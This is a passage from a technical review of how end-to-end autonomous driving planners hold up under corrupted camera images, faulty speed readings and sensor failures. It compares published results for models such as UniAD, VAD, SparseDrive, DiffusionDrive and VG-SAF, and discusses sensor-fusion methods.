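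MomAD compares each candidate path with the previous path and selects the closest one. It measures closeness by Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a point on one path and the nearest point on the other. It then combines the selected candidate's features with those of the previous frame's plans and generates a new set of paths. One bad frame is therefore less likely to make the car swerve. But if the previous path was wrong, this preference for consistency can prolong the error.

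### Six planners under the same corruptions

Fang and colleagues report the most detailed figures, from running six released planners on corrupted nuScenes data before applying their adaptation method. Besides UniAD, SparseDrive, DiffusionDrive and CoIRL-AD, they tested ST-P3, an older planner that picks the path with the lowest penalty on a map of the scene, and DistillDrive, which also considers several paths. The noise, fog, snow and brightness changes are at the highest of five severities. The last column combines motion blur with random errors of about one metre in position and two degrees in heading.

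Each cell gives the L2 error in metres, followed by the collision rate in per cent.

| Planner | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Snow | Brightness | Position noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 / 1.61 | 5.29 / 5.13 | 5.77 / 5.38 | 7.69 / 6.58 | 4.06 / 2.42 | 3.94 / 3.08 |
| UniAD | 0.94 / 0.29 | 1.38 / 0.95 | 1.03 / 0.32 | 1.18 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.33 | 1.68 / 1.30 |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 / 0.07 | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.63 / 0.12 | 0.97 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 1.14 / 0.77 |
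| SparseDrive | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.20 | 1.26 / 0.76 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 1.03 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.26 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.26 | 0.63 / 0.19 |

For SparseDrive, the table uses the clean scores that Sun and colleagues published and noise scores calculated from another experiment in Fang and colleagues' paper. These are closer to the scoring in the rest of the row than the results of Fang and colleagues' main noise test. That test scored SparseDrive differently from the other planners, by the error at the end of each period and only on frames with three full seconds of recording ahead. On that basis, its scores went from 1.13 to 1.50 metres and from 0.30% to 1.30%.

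Under Gaussian noise, every planner except CoIRL-AD had an L2 error at least a quarter higher than without it and a collision rate more than three times as high. UniAD and DiffusionDrive worsened by similar proportions, but UniAD started from a higher collision rate, so it had between six and seven more collisions per 1,000 plans, compared with about two more for DiffusionDrive.

The timing of the collisions also differed. Within the first second of the plan, UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.13% to 0.81%, while DiffusionDrive's stayed between 0.02% and 0.03%. Nearly all of DiffusionDrive's extra collisions came later in the path. A real car drives only the beginning of each plan before the model makes a new one, so UniAD's early collisions are more serious. DiffusionDrive would have time to correct its path if the next image were better.

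The most harmful corruption depends on the planner. Snow was worst for ST-P3, whose L2 error more than doubled, and it caused the most collisions for DiffusionDrive and CoIRL-AD. For UniAD, DistillDrive and SparseDrive, position noise combined with blur did the most damage. Even with mild noise of 0.2 metres and half a degree, plus blur, UniAD's L2 error was 1.62 metres, higher than under the most severe Gaussian noise. With noise of four metres and ten degrees, plus blur, it reached 4.05 metres. Because the position noise was always combined with blur, we can't tell from these results how much of the damage came from position noise alone.

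The last column shows almost no effect on CoIRL-AD, which may overstate its robustness. Fang and colleagues explain how the position noise enters each of the other five planners but describe no such route for CoIRL-AD, so blur may have been the only disturbance that affected it. In snow, its L2 error hardly changed, but its collision rate nearly tripled.

Synthetic fog appears to affect most of the planners only mildly, but this is weak evidence that they are safe in real fog, because Agnihotri and colleagues found that synthetic fog scores predict real ones poorly. Fang and colleagues' contrast test also gives reason for doubt. When they gradually lowered and then restored the contrast of the images, UniAD's L2 error averaged 1.24 metres and DiffusionDrive's 0.83 metres. Both figures are well above those for the severest fog filter, even though real fog degrades a camera image mainly by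 reducing its contrast.

No type of planner was clearly the best. SparseDrive, DistillDrive and DiffusionDrive are the fairest to compare because they use a similar kind of perception. DiffusionDrive had far fewer collisions than the other two under position noise and blur, but only slightly fewer in snow and no fewer in fog. In snow, its L2 error was the highest of the three. Brightness changes barely affected DistillDrive's L2 error but raised SparseDrive's and DiffusionDrive's by about 0.2 metres, so systems with similar perception designs can still have different weaknesses.

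Many of these differences come from only a few colliding plans. With about 6,000 validation frames, a collision rate of 0.08% is around five plans and 0.12% is around seven. Fang and colleagues' results on a harder subset show how unstable such rates can be. They selected Singapore scenes with close interaction between road users, which made up less than 5% of the test data there, and ran a version of SparseDrive trained only in Boston. Its collision rate was 1.15% on clean images, 0.51% in fog and 0.19% with altered brightness. Fog is unlikely to have made the planner safer, so the small sample is a more plausible explanation.

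The same Boston model also shows that features can leave the familiar range without a sensor fault. Its L2 error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, with clean images in both cities. For comparison, the standard SparseDrive had an error of 0.85 metres in the most severe snow.

### Weather on nuScenes-C

A second set of results comes from *GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tested four planners on the snow, rain and fog of nuScenes-C. It reports collision rates but no L2 errors for this test. The collision rates below are percentages, averaged over the three-second plan.

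| Planner | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| MomAD | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GraphWorld | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The four planners are practically equal on clean data, but in bad weather SparseDrive's collision rate roughly quadruples, while GraphWorld's and MomAD's about double. A planner's clean score is therefore a poor guide to how it will cope with bad weather. GraphWorld and MomAD differ by 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points, or about one plan in the whole validation set, which is too little to rank them. The later *MomWorld* (2026) reports the lowest or joint-lowest collision rate at every point in the plan for all three kinds of weather.

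GraphWorld limits which road users can influence the plan. It links the car only to those within a set distance, ten metres in the best-scoring version, and does not link other road users to each other. It also carries a summary of recent motion from frame to frame. In clean tests, linking everyone to everyone raised the collision rate at six seconds from 1.95% to 2.23%, which suggests that irrelevant objects can disturb a plan. GraphWorld's filter might also keep out some of the false objects that bad weather creates, but the paper does not test it separately in those conditions.

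In snow, GraphWorld's collision rate rises from 0.07% one second into the plan to 0.28% at three seconds, while SparseDrive's rises from 0.13% to 0.50%. GraphWorld's lead grows in percentage points, but both rates increase about fourfold. Song and colleagues conclude from the growing lead that GraphWorld better resists the build-up of error over time. However, its advantage is already present in the first second, which suggests a better initial reading of the scene rather than slower error growth.

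The two sets of weather results also differ on whether fog or snow is worse. On nuScenes-C, SparseDrive has more collisions in fog than in snow, but in Fang and colleagues' test, snow causes four times as many collisions as fog. The two teams used different simulation software, so "fog" is not the same condition in both tables.

### Whether better perception gives better plans

If corrupted features harm the plan, better features should improve it. Most of the evidence comes from clean images, where feature quality and plan quality are loosely related.

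Sun and colleagues built a larger version of SparseDrive with a bigger image network and images twice as wide and high. Its detection score rose from 41.8 to 49.6 out of 100, and its tracking score from 38.6 to 50.1. L2 error fell only from 0.61 to 0.58 metres, and the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.06%, possibly because many of the additional detections were of objects that did not affect the path. The smaller model also had few collisions to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

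Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found larger gains on NAVSIM. They trained a planner's features to resemble those of a large pretrained vision network, without changing the planner's design. For TransFuser, which regresses a single path, accuracy in labelling the scene from above rose from 36.4 to 39.1 out of 100, and the planning score rose from 83.6 to 89.0.

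A control experiment repeated the training with a vision network that had random, untrained parameters. Scene labelling fell to 30.7 and planning to 82.0. Perception and planning moved in the same direction both times, which supports a causal link, but the changes were not proportional. Planning rose 5.4 points when perception rose 2.7, and fell only 1.6 points when perception fell 5.7.

The reported gain for DiffusionDrive, from 84.5 to 91.9, is less convincing. Most of its component scores barely change, but its route progress score rises from 87.5 to 98.2. TransFuser's progress score was already 97.9 before the new training. The DiffusionDrive baseline may therefore come from a different version of the scoring code.

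More detailed features can also make driving worse. Holtz and colleagues started with a bird's-eye-view grid of 100 by 100 cells, a fine grid of the kind that helps a detector locate objects. The planner completed 36% of the Bench2Drive routes successfully. Hiding the cells at the far left and right, without any retraining, raised this to 41%. When they also merged the cells into four-by-four blocks and retrained the planner, success reached 57%. Five-by-five blocks were too coarse, and success dropped back to 41%.

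Holtz and colleagues suspect that the fine grid lets the planner memorise landmarks that happened to accompany certain actions in training. The planned path's average error was 1.45 metres with the full grid and 1.43 metres with the four-by-four blocks, so the usual open-loop comparison would have shown almost none of the improvement. The benefit was smaller on NAVSIM's real recordings, where removing the merging step lowered the score of 86.6 by 1.0 point.

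Restoring detection scores in fog or snow does not prove that a method also restores the plan. Features that help a detector find an additional distant car may make no difference to the planned path, and a planner that relies on the wrong features can fail even when the detections are good.

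## Planning from the car's own speed when the cameras fail

A planner can keep its scores in fog because it hardly used its cameras even in clear weather. Most recorded driving continues the car's present motion. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction usually comes close to what the human driver did. A car moving steadily at 10 metres a second will be about 30 metres ahead in three seconds, and a model can predict that from ego status alone. Learning to find lanes and vehicles in images is much harder and, on most of these recordings, brings the plan little closer to the human path.

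Li and colleagues scored a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed. Its L2 error was 0.83 metres and its collision rate was 1.08%. UniAD without ego status had a larger L2 error (1.03 metres) but a lower collision rate (0.77%).

### Planners that see no images

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear demonstration of planning from the car's own motion. Its model, AD-MLP, is a small network with no camera or lidar input. It receives 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current speed and acceleration (including turning), and the navigation command. AD-MLP had an L2 error of 0.29 metres and a collision rate of 0.19%, compared with 0.37 metres and 0.14% for VAD. The difference in collision rate amounts to two or three of the 4,819 samples.

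AD-MLP's L2 error was 0.97 metres when it received only the car's past positions and headings. Adding acceleration cut the error to 0.49 metres, then adding speed cut it to 0.35 and adding the command cut it to 0.29. The command gives the model more information than it seems to, because the benchmark derives it from the human driver's future path. The command is "turn left" if the car moved more than two metres to the left over the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues call their model an impractical toy and present it as a criticism of the benchmark.

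Li and colleagues objected to using the past trajectory as an input because a human driver produced it. Their version, Ego-MLP, uses only ego status and the command, and had a trajectory error of 0.35 metres and a collision rate of 0.37%. Under the same scoring, VAD with ego status in its planner had an error of 0.37 metres and a collision rate of 0.33%. With six cameras and a full perception system, VAD therefore had about two fewer collisions in 5,119 plans.

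How well planning from the car's own speed works depends on the data. *Bridging Past and Future* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists AD-MLP's open-loop L2 error on Bench2Drive as 3.64 metres, compared with 0.73 for UniAD. In the closed-loop test, AD-MLP completed none of the routes successfully.

### Blanking VAD's cameras

To find out what the cameras contribute when the planner also receives ego status, Li and colleagues took the released VAD model and altered either the images or the speed reading, without retraining the model.

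| Input to VAD | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Detection score | Mapping score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 | 0.33 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Snow | 0.45 | 0.32 | 36.1 | 29.4 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Glare | 0.44 | 0.26 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 29.1 | 13.0 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
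| Speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Speed reading 1.5 times too high | 3.20 | 3.08 | 45.5 | 47.0 |

With blank images, VAD detects nothing and maps nothing, yet its path moves only nine centimetres further from the human one on average.

Fog slightly lowered VAD's collision rate, from 0.33% to 0.30%, but this doesn't show that fog makes VAD safer. These rates are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds. Over the full three seconds, the rate was 0.67% without fog and 0.68% with it. The decrease comes almost entirely from the two-second rate and amounts to about four fewer plans that led to a collision.

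Blank images did raise VAD's collision rate over three seconds, from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 plans to 62, so VAD does benefit somewhat from its cameras. But part of the increase may have come from the unfamiliar input, since VAD was never trained on blank images. Ego-MLP, which uses no images at all, did better on both measures than VAD with blank images.

The speed reading had a far larger effect. Halving it or raising it by half produced about half the L2 error that setting it to zero did. The length of the planned path is evidently almost proportional to the reading, even though the images still show the true surroundings and the perception scores do not change. When Li and colleagues set the speed to 100 metres a second, the average error was 208 metres.

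An appendix to the same paper reports the control experiment. VAD without ego status had an L2 error of 1.25 metres and a collision rate of 1.09% on normal images. With blank images, these rose to 4.33 metres and 7.63%. The same design thus depends heavily on its cameras when it has no speed reading. It also scores much worse on normal images than the version with ego status, which gives developers a reason to keep ego status in.

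Ego status can still reach the planner through the bird's-eye-view grid, even when it is left out of the planner's direct inputs. Li and colleagues found that adding ego status to the grid hardly changed the encoder's detection score (51.7 with it, 51.5 without) but cut VAD's L2 planning error from 1.25 to 0.72 metres.

Ego status also seems to change what a model learns from images. Li and colleagues trained their own simple planner with and without ego status. With it, training error fell much faster, and the strongest bird's-eye-view features lay close around the car and often behind it, rather than mostly ahead as they did without it. They conclude that the planner with ego status learned almost nothing useful from its cameras. A map of strong features is only indirect evidence for this, but it fits the blank-image results.

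### BridgeAD without its cameras

Blank images affect BridgeAD, the planner that Zhang and colleagues introduce, quite differently. Its L2 error rises from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. With only the front camera working, the figures are 0.68 metres and 0.22%. Losing the other five cameras raises L2 error only slightly but more than doubles the collision rate, although that increase is only about eight more colliding plans in the validation set.

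BridgeAD takes no ego status as input, but it stores its planning queries from the three previous frames, which give it some record of its recent plans. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that BridgeAD was also trained to predict ego status. The model therefore has to estimate the car's motion largely from the images. When the images are blank, it loses both its view of the surroundings and its speed estimate, and the stored queries help little once they also come from blank frames.

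This explanation fits the contrast with VAD, but the two planners differ in many other ways. VAD's collapse without ego status is stronger evidence, because VAD's basic design is the same with and without it.

### Robustness or blindness

A small change in score under fog can mean that the model still reads the foggy image well, or that it never used the image much. Blanking the images separates the two, because it shows how much there was to lose. One simple way to express the result is:

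share of the cameras' benefit lost = (E_fog − E_clean) / (E_blank − E_clean)

where E is the L2 error under each condition. For VAD this is (0.45 − 0.37) / (0.46 − 0.37), or roughly nine-tenths. Fog removed nearly everything the cameras had contributed to L2 error, and the damage looked small only because the contribution was small. Suppose another planner also scored 0.37 metres on clean images and 0.45 in fog, but 3.00 with blank images. It would have lost only 3% of the benefit, and calling it robust would be fair.

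Whether degraded camera images still help a planner can depend on the measure. VAD had fewer collisions with foggy images than with blank ones, so the foggy images still helped it avoid some obstacles.

The same caution applies to CoIRL-AD. Its L2 error barely changed in Fang and colleagues' tests, but that alone is not evidence of robustness. The model collided more often in snow, so the images do affect its plans.

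Researchers have begun to use blank images as a baseline. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes from the images the object that a model gives as its reason for acting, then compares the resulting change in the path with the change that blank images cause. The ratio of the two can mislead without the absolute distances, because a trivial response to a missing object can look large if blanking the cameras barely moves the path.

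### Why a wrong speed reading is a serious fault

A planner like VAD in effect depends on the car's measured speed instead of its six cameras. But a speed sensor on a driven wheel reads too high when the wheel spins on ice, which may happen in the same weather that covers the cameras with snow.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a queue of traffic 35 metres ahead. If its speed is misread as 15 metres a second, a planner that projects that speed forward for three seconds will place its last waypoint 45 metres ahead, beyond the back of the queue. If the reading sticks at zero, the planner will plan to stop, and the controller may brake hard on an open road. In VAD's open-loop results, a reading that was too high led to a collision rate of 3.08%, compared with 1.71% for one that was too low, though the L2 errors were almost identical. The 7.98% rate with the reading at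 zero is harder to interpret, because many of those collisions are probably recorded vehicles driving into a car that has stopped in front of them, which real drivers would try to avoid.

Tang and colleagues repeated the speed test in closed loop on Bench2Drive. VAD's driving score was 44.4 with the correct reading, 41.2 with half the true speed, 22.8 with one and a half times the true speed and 14.6 with zero. If VAD only continued at the speed it was given, a reading that was always half the true value would soon bring it to a stop. Since its score fell only slightly at half speed, it evidently used other information too, perhaps because Bench2Drive has more situations that call for a change of speed.

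### Newer planners and language-based models

Ego status remains a common input. *S2Planner* (2026), for example, uses speed, acceleration and past positions together with three front-facing cameras, and describes itself as a camera-and-ego-state planner rather than an image-only one.

Vision-language-action models often receive ego status as text. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, which takes one front image and a prompt containing ego status and three seconds of history. Removing the image raised the model's L2 error on nuScenes by only 7%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that puts the car on course for a crash, removing the image lowered the model's safety score by 15%, from 1.56 to 1.33 out of 5.

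That score was already poor with the camera working, when the model collided in 77% of runs. Reducing the images to a tenth of their resolution in each direction lowered the score to 1.07, which is worse than with no image at all. A blank-image test therefore doesn't show the worst case, because a degraded image can mislead the model.

Closed-loop tests do not always expose the shortcut either. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on nuPlan, another large set of real recordings. In closed loop, a version with no images scored 92.5 out of 100, and one with images and written reasoning scored 92.4. The researchers then gave a model with images a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's true speed. The end of its planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car.

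The most detailed evidence comes from tests of Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning and then generates a 6.4-second path. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's motion history changed the forward part of the path about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about twelve in a second set of clips with roadworks, crowds and odd manoeuvres. The difference mostly disappeared for sideways movement. If its cameras failed, such a model might keep its speed while losing much of the information it needs to steer.

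Cercola and colleagues used simulation to test whether the model had missed the obstacles. They built pairs of scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's visual features, yet 58% of the planned paths ran into it. In closed-loop tests, they stopped the vehicle ahead in 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a crash. The model slowed by about two metres a second but still hit the vehicle in 13 of those scenes. All the images were clean, so better perception features would not by themselves have fixed the problem.

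### Reducing the dependence

The most direct remedy is to withhold ego status. Doing so made VAD depend on its cameras but greatly increased its L2 error on clean data, though BridgeAD scores well without ego status. But a model can still infer the car's speed from movement between video frames. When Cercola and colleagues repeated a single frame to VaVAM, which receives video but no ego status, its planned paths became too short to reach the obstacle. A frozen camera could have the same effect on a moving car. In closed loop with normal video, VaVAM crashed as often as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same scenes and left the road in most runs.

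Other methods keep ego status as an input but discourage the planner from relying on it. Developers can train on a larger share of turns and other difficult scenes, or use dropout, which hides an input in randomly chosen training examples. Tang and colleagues argue that these methods don't remove the shortcut. In their model, AdaptiveAD, one branch builds its bird's-eye-view grid without ego status, another branch uses ego status, and a later stage combines the two.

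Because the separation keeps the car's measured motion out of the first branch, that branch blurs moving objects. Training therefore makes its grid more like the other branch's. Some speed information could leak into the first branch this way, though Tang and colleagues expect very little.

With the speed reading at zero, AdaptiveAD's L2 error was 4.08 metres, compared with 5.54 for VAD in the same tests. Since AdaptiveAD started from a lower error, both errors grew about ninefold. On Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD kept 40% of its driving score, compared with 33% for VAD. AdaptiveAD depends less on the speed reading than VAD does, but a stuck speed sensor would still ruin its plan.

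Cercola and colleagues adjusted Alpamayo-1.5's path as the model generated it, without changing the model. The model turns noise into a path in steps, and at each step their method pushes against any movement past a safe stopping point. They calculate that point from the obstacle's distance and length, the car's own length and a safety margin. When given the obstacle's exact position, the method prevented all 13 collisions in the braking test, so the model was able to produce a safe stop.

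A real car would have to estimate that position. At simulated sites that were new to the method, using estimates from the model's own visual features cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65% to 12%. The same estimator failed on images from a different simulator. After retraining on those images, it still could not reliably distinguish a stopped vehicle from one that kept moving. Fog or a dirty lens would also change the images, so they could disable this correction when the planner needed it.

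## Combining cameras, lidar, radar and stored images

Lidar and radar sense the road independently of the cameras. Whether their data helps a planner when the cameras fail depends on how the model combines its sensors and which failures its training included.

### Joining sensors on a grid or through attention

BEVFusion, a widely used object detector, can assign a lidar point directly to a cell of its bird's-eye-view grid because the point comes with a distance. A camera pixel has only a direction, so the model estimates how likely each distance is for each part of the image and spreads the image features along the line of sight accordingly. For example, most of the features from a patch that shows a parked car might go into the cells about 20 metres ahead. Each cell then has one set of numbers from the cameras and one from the lidar. The model joins the two sets into a single list, and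 a small network mixes it with the lists of neighbouring cells.

Attention can combine sensors without a shared grid. TransFuser runs one network on the camera image and another on the lidar data, and each network attends to the other's features at several stages. In other models, object queries collect information from both sensors. Wolters, Gilg and colleagues (2025), in *SpaRC-AD*, added radar to SparseDrive in this way. Each object query attends to the radar returns with weights

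wᵢ ∝ exp( q·kᵢ/√n − α·‖p − pᵢ‖/r )

where q is the query, kᵢ describes radar return i, n is the length of these vectors, p and pᵢ are the positions of the object and the return, r is a fixed distance that sets the scale, and α determines how much distance counts. Suppose α is 5, r is 50 metres, and two returns match the query equally well. A return 1 metre from the object then gets nearly seven times the weight of one 20 metres away.

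Tao and colleagues point out that in both designs the weights depend on what the features contain, not on the physical condition of the sensor that produced them.

### Why a working second sensor may not help

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) removed all the lidar data from BEVFusion's input. Its detection score fell from 66.9 out of 100 to 0.0, although all six cameras still worked. A camera-only detector in the same study scored 32.6, so the images contained useful information that BEVFusion could not use. With lidar but no cameras, BEVFusion still scored 56.2.

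One cause is that if precise lidar distances are always available during training, the model gains little from learning to locate objects by camera. Another is that some models use lidar to help place image features on the grid, so a lidar failure also degrades the camera features. When Zhang and colleagues forced a later model of their own to use only lidar-guided image features, it scored 0.0 without lidar. The same model scored 31.6 when it used image features placed without lidar's help.

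Which sensor matters most depends on the task. Tao and colleagues found that TransFuser drove worse with a damaged camera than with a damaged lidar. They attribute this to the model relying more on the camera in cities, where, for example, lidar cannot show the colour of a traffic light. *MAMMOTH* (2026) tested an off-road driving model that uses a colour camera, a thermal camera and 3D points, switching off one sensor at a time. Losing the 3D points led to a high collision rate.

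### Dropping sensors at random in training

The simplest remedy is sensor dropout, which blanks a whole sensor in some training examples so that the model must use the rest. A common method keeps both cameras and lidar in half the examples, removes the lidar in a quarter and removes the cameras in a quarter.

This recipe worked badly when applied to BEVFusion without other changes. Zhang and colleagues report that the score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but the score on clean data fell from 66.9 to 56.1, and even the score without cameras fell from 56.2 to 44.1. How well the recipe works seems to depend on the detector's design. In the same comparison, CMT, an attention-based detector trained with the same recipe, scored 69.7 on clean data and 37.8 without lidar.

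*MambaFusion* (2026) used a dropout rate of 15%. The detector kept 85% of its average precision without cameras and 67% without lidar.

Performance also depends on which sensors are removed during training. Zhang and colleagues' own model scored 5.2 without lidar when training had removed only the cameras, compared with 32.8 when training had removed each sensor equally often. Without cameras, it scored 34.8 when training had removed only the lidar, compared with 63.6 under equal removal. Scores with all sensors working stayed within one point across these training mixes, so testing only under those conditions would have revealed almost nothing about either weakness.

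*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) proposes removing whichever sensor the model currently attends to most, instead of a random one. The method is for robot arms but could suit driving models that rely heavily on one sensor.

### Separate experts for each combination of sensors

Another approach is to train separate parts of the network, called experts, for different combinations of sensors. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, a detector with one expert for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. A small router network sends each object query to one expert based on the features around that query. If mud covers one camera, queries in that direction can go to the lidar expert while the others continue to use both sensors.

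MoME builds on CMT and outscored it by 71.2 to 70.3 on clean data, 42.5 to 38.3 without lidar, and 63.6 to 61.7 without cameras. It took 274 milliseconds per frame, 4 more than CMT. When Park and colleagues replaced the router by running all three experts and keeping the most confident answer, the score on clean data fell to 33.4, because each expert had learned its own scale of confidence.

MoME's router responds much more to missing sensors than to poor data. With the lidar off, it sent 92% of queries to the camera expert. In simulated fog it sent 99% to the expert that uses both sensors, and in snow 95%, almost the same as the 94% on clean data. This is expected, because complete sensor loss was the only sensor failure in its training. MoME still scored slightly higher than CMT in fog (67.9 against 66.3), but switching experts is very unlikely to explain the difference.

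Zhang and colleagues instead gave BEVFusion a second camera path that never uses lidar, plus a router that mixes the two paths. Their version, Grace-BEV, scored 68.3 on clean data, 32.8 without lidar and 63.6 without cameras, and added about 0.05 milliseconds per frame. The extra work is in training, which has to proceed in stages, beginning with the camera path alone. When everything was trained together from the start, the system scored only 41.6 on clean data.

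Without lidar, Grace-BEV does only about as well as the camera-only detector. It prevents the collapse but cannot replace the distances the lidar would have measured. All these scores measure detection, and planning may improve much less.

### Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion

Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion (VG-SAF), the planner that Tao and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is designed to ignore only the muddy part of an image and keep using the rest.

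Training starts with a fault simulator, which damages a clean camera image or lidar grid and records the damage in a map M. Each pixel in M has a value from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). Because the simulator creates the damage, nobody has to label it by hand.

One network processes the camera image, labelling its parts and estimating depth, while another labels the lidar grid and detects objects. For each cell, both networks also output a number V that should rise as the data become less reliable. Training compares the clean and damaged versions of the same scene and pulls V towards a target:

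log V_target = log V_clean + αM

With α = 3, the value for most of these tasks, V should be about 20 times its clean value for a destroyed pixel and about 4.5 times for a half-damaged one. Training also gives damaged pixels less weight in the ordinary tasks, so the network isn't pushed to predict what is behind the mud.

The planner uses V in two ways. First, it multiplies the features in each cell by

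local gate = exp(−ηV)

where η is a positive number set in training. If η is 0.1, a clean cell with V = 1 keeps 90% of its strength and a destroyed one with V = 20 keeps 14%.

Second, it divides a total weight of one between the camera and the lidar. It calculates the lower quartile of V for each sensor, the value that a quarter of the cells fall below, and gives more weight to the sensor with the lower quartile. Mud on a tenth of the lens barely changes the quartile, so the camera keeps its weight and the local gate handles the mud. If the whole image goes dark, the quartile rises and weight shifts to the lidar. Neither sensor's weight can drop below 15%, in case its data still contain some useful detail.

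The model then averages each sensor's gated features over the whole map, combines the two results and produces four waypoints one after another. It also outputs an uncertainty, U, calculated from the combined features and the worst cell of each sensor. The training loss is

loss = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖₁ / U + 2 log U

where ŷₜ and yₜ are the planned and recorded positions at waypoint t. Raising U softens the penalty for a bad path but adds to the second term. The loss is lowest when U is half the average error, so if the waypoints miss by 0.6 metres on average, the best value is 0.3. There is only one U for the whole path. It can warn that the plan is doubtful but not that the first waypoint is sound and the fourth is not.

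Tao and colleagues tested the planner in closed loop on Longest6, a set of 36 routes in the CARLA simulator averaging 1.5 kilometres. They picked a fault at random for each route and applied it to every frame. Each cell below gives the driving score, the percentage of the route completed and the infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The driving score is the product of the other two, calculated for each route and then averaged.

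| Planner | Camera faults | Lidar faults | Faults in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 / 73.2 / 0.25 | – | – |
| Lidar only | – | 16.8 / 67.4 / 0.23 | – |
| Both, equal weights | 14.7 / 68.5 / 0.22 | 16.2 / 71.8 / 0.24 | 10.8 / 62.3 / 0.18 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 / 84.6 / 0.40 | 36.4 / 88.7 / 0.44 | 24.5 / 77.4 / 0.34 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 / 91.2 / 0.51 | 44.9 / 92.5 / 0.53 | 38.2 / 86.8 / 0.47 |

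When the cameras were faulty, the planner that always weighted camera and lidar equally scored no better than the camera-only planner, even though its lidar was undamaged.

VG-SAF beat TransFuser by 10.5 points with camera faults, 8.5 with lidar faults and 13.7 with both. Scores varied by five to seven points between runs, so the size of each margin is uncertain, but VG-SAF led in all three cases. Tao and colleagues give no scores for undamaged sensors, which is a more serious problem. VG-SAF may simply be a better planner than TransFuser, and part of its lead would then have nothing to do with faults. If VG-SAF was trained on the simulated faults and TransFuser was not, some of the gain could also come from that training rather than from the gates.

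A separate test switched off the gates inside the trained model. With about half of both sensors' data damaged, the typical waypoint error was 1.3 metres with no gates, 0.4 metres with only the division between sensors active, and 0.3 metres with both mechanisms. The comparison probably overstates the gates' value, because the rest of the network had learned to work with gated features.

A complete lidar failure raised V 58-fold and a camera blackout raised it 37-fold, but a colour shift hardly changed it. When damage to both sensors increased together, the model shifted weight from the lidar to the camera, although the camera was no more reliable. This happens because V has a wider range for lidar than for the camera, so the two values aren't truly comparable.

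### Radar with cameras

SpaRC-AD adds radar to a planner. On undamaged data, the radar's speed readings helped cut the average error in estimating other road users' speeds to 0.17 metres a second, from 0.26 with SparseDrive. The detection score rose from 41.8 to 46.6. Radar does not detect paint, and the score for mapping lane dividers fell slightly, from 57.0 to 55.4.

On nuScenes, Wolters and colleagues cut SparseDrive's L2 error from 0.61 to 0.50 metres, while the collision rate went from 0.08% to 0.09%, a difference of less than one plan. Some of the improvement in L2 error may come from radar revealing the car's own speed. SparseDrive receives no speed reading, but a parked car ahead approaches the radar at the speed the car is driving. Unless the radar data are corrected for this, they would give the planner a good estimate of the car's speed.

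The collision results are more convincing in difficult scenes. The collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.09% on a set of turns selected from nuScenes, and from 2.33% to 1.61% for six-second plans on the whole validation set. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 39.9 to 55.6 and the success rate from 10% to 30%. However, those tests used a subset of only ten routes, so the number of successful routes rose from one to three.

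Wolters and colleagues recommend radar partly for its robustness in bad weather, but they did not test SpaRC-AD with corrupted images or a failed radar. They show rain and night scenes only as individual examples. RoboDriveVLM, which adds lidar and radar to a language-based planner, was tested with such corruptions.

### Stored images of the route

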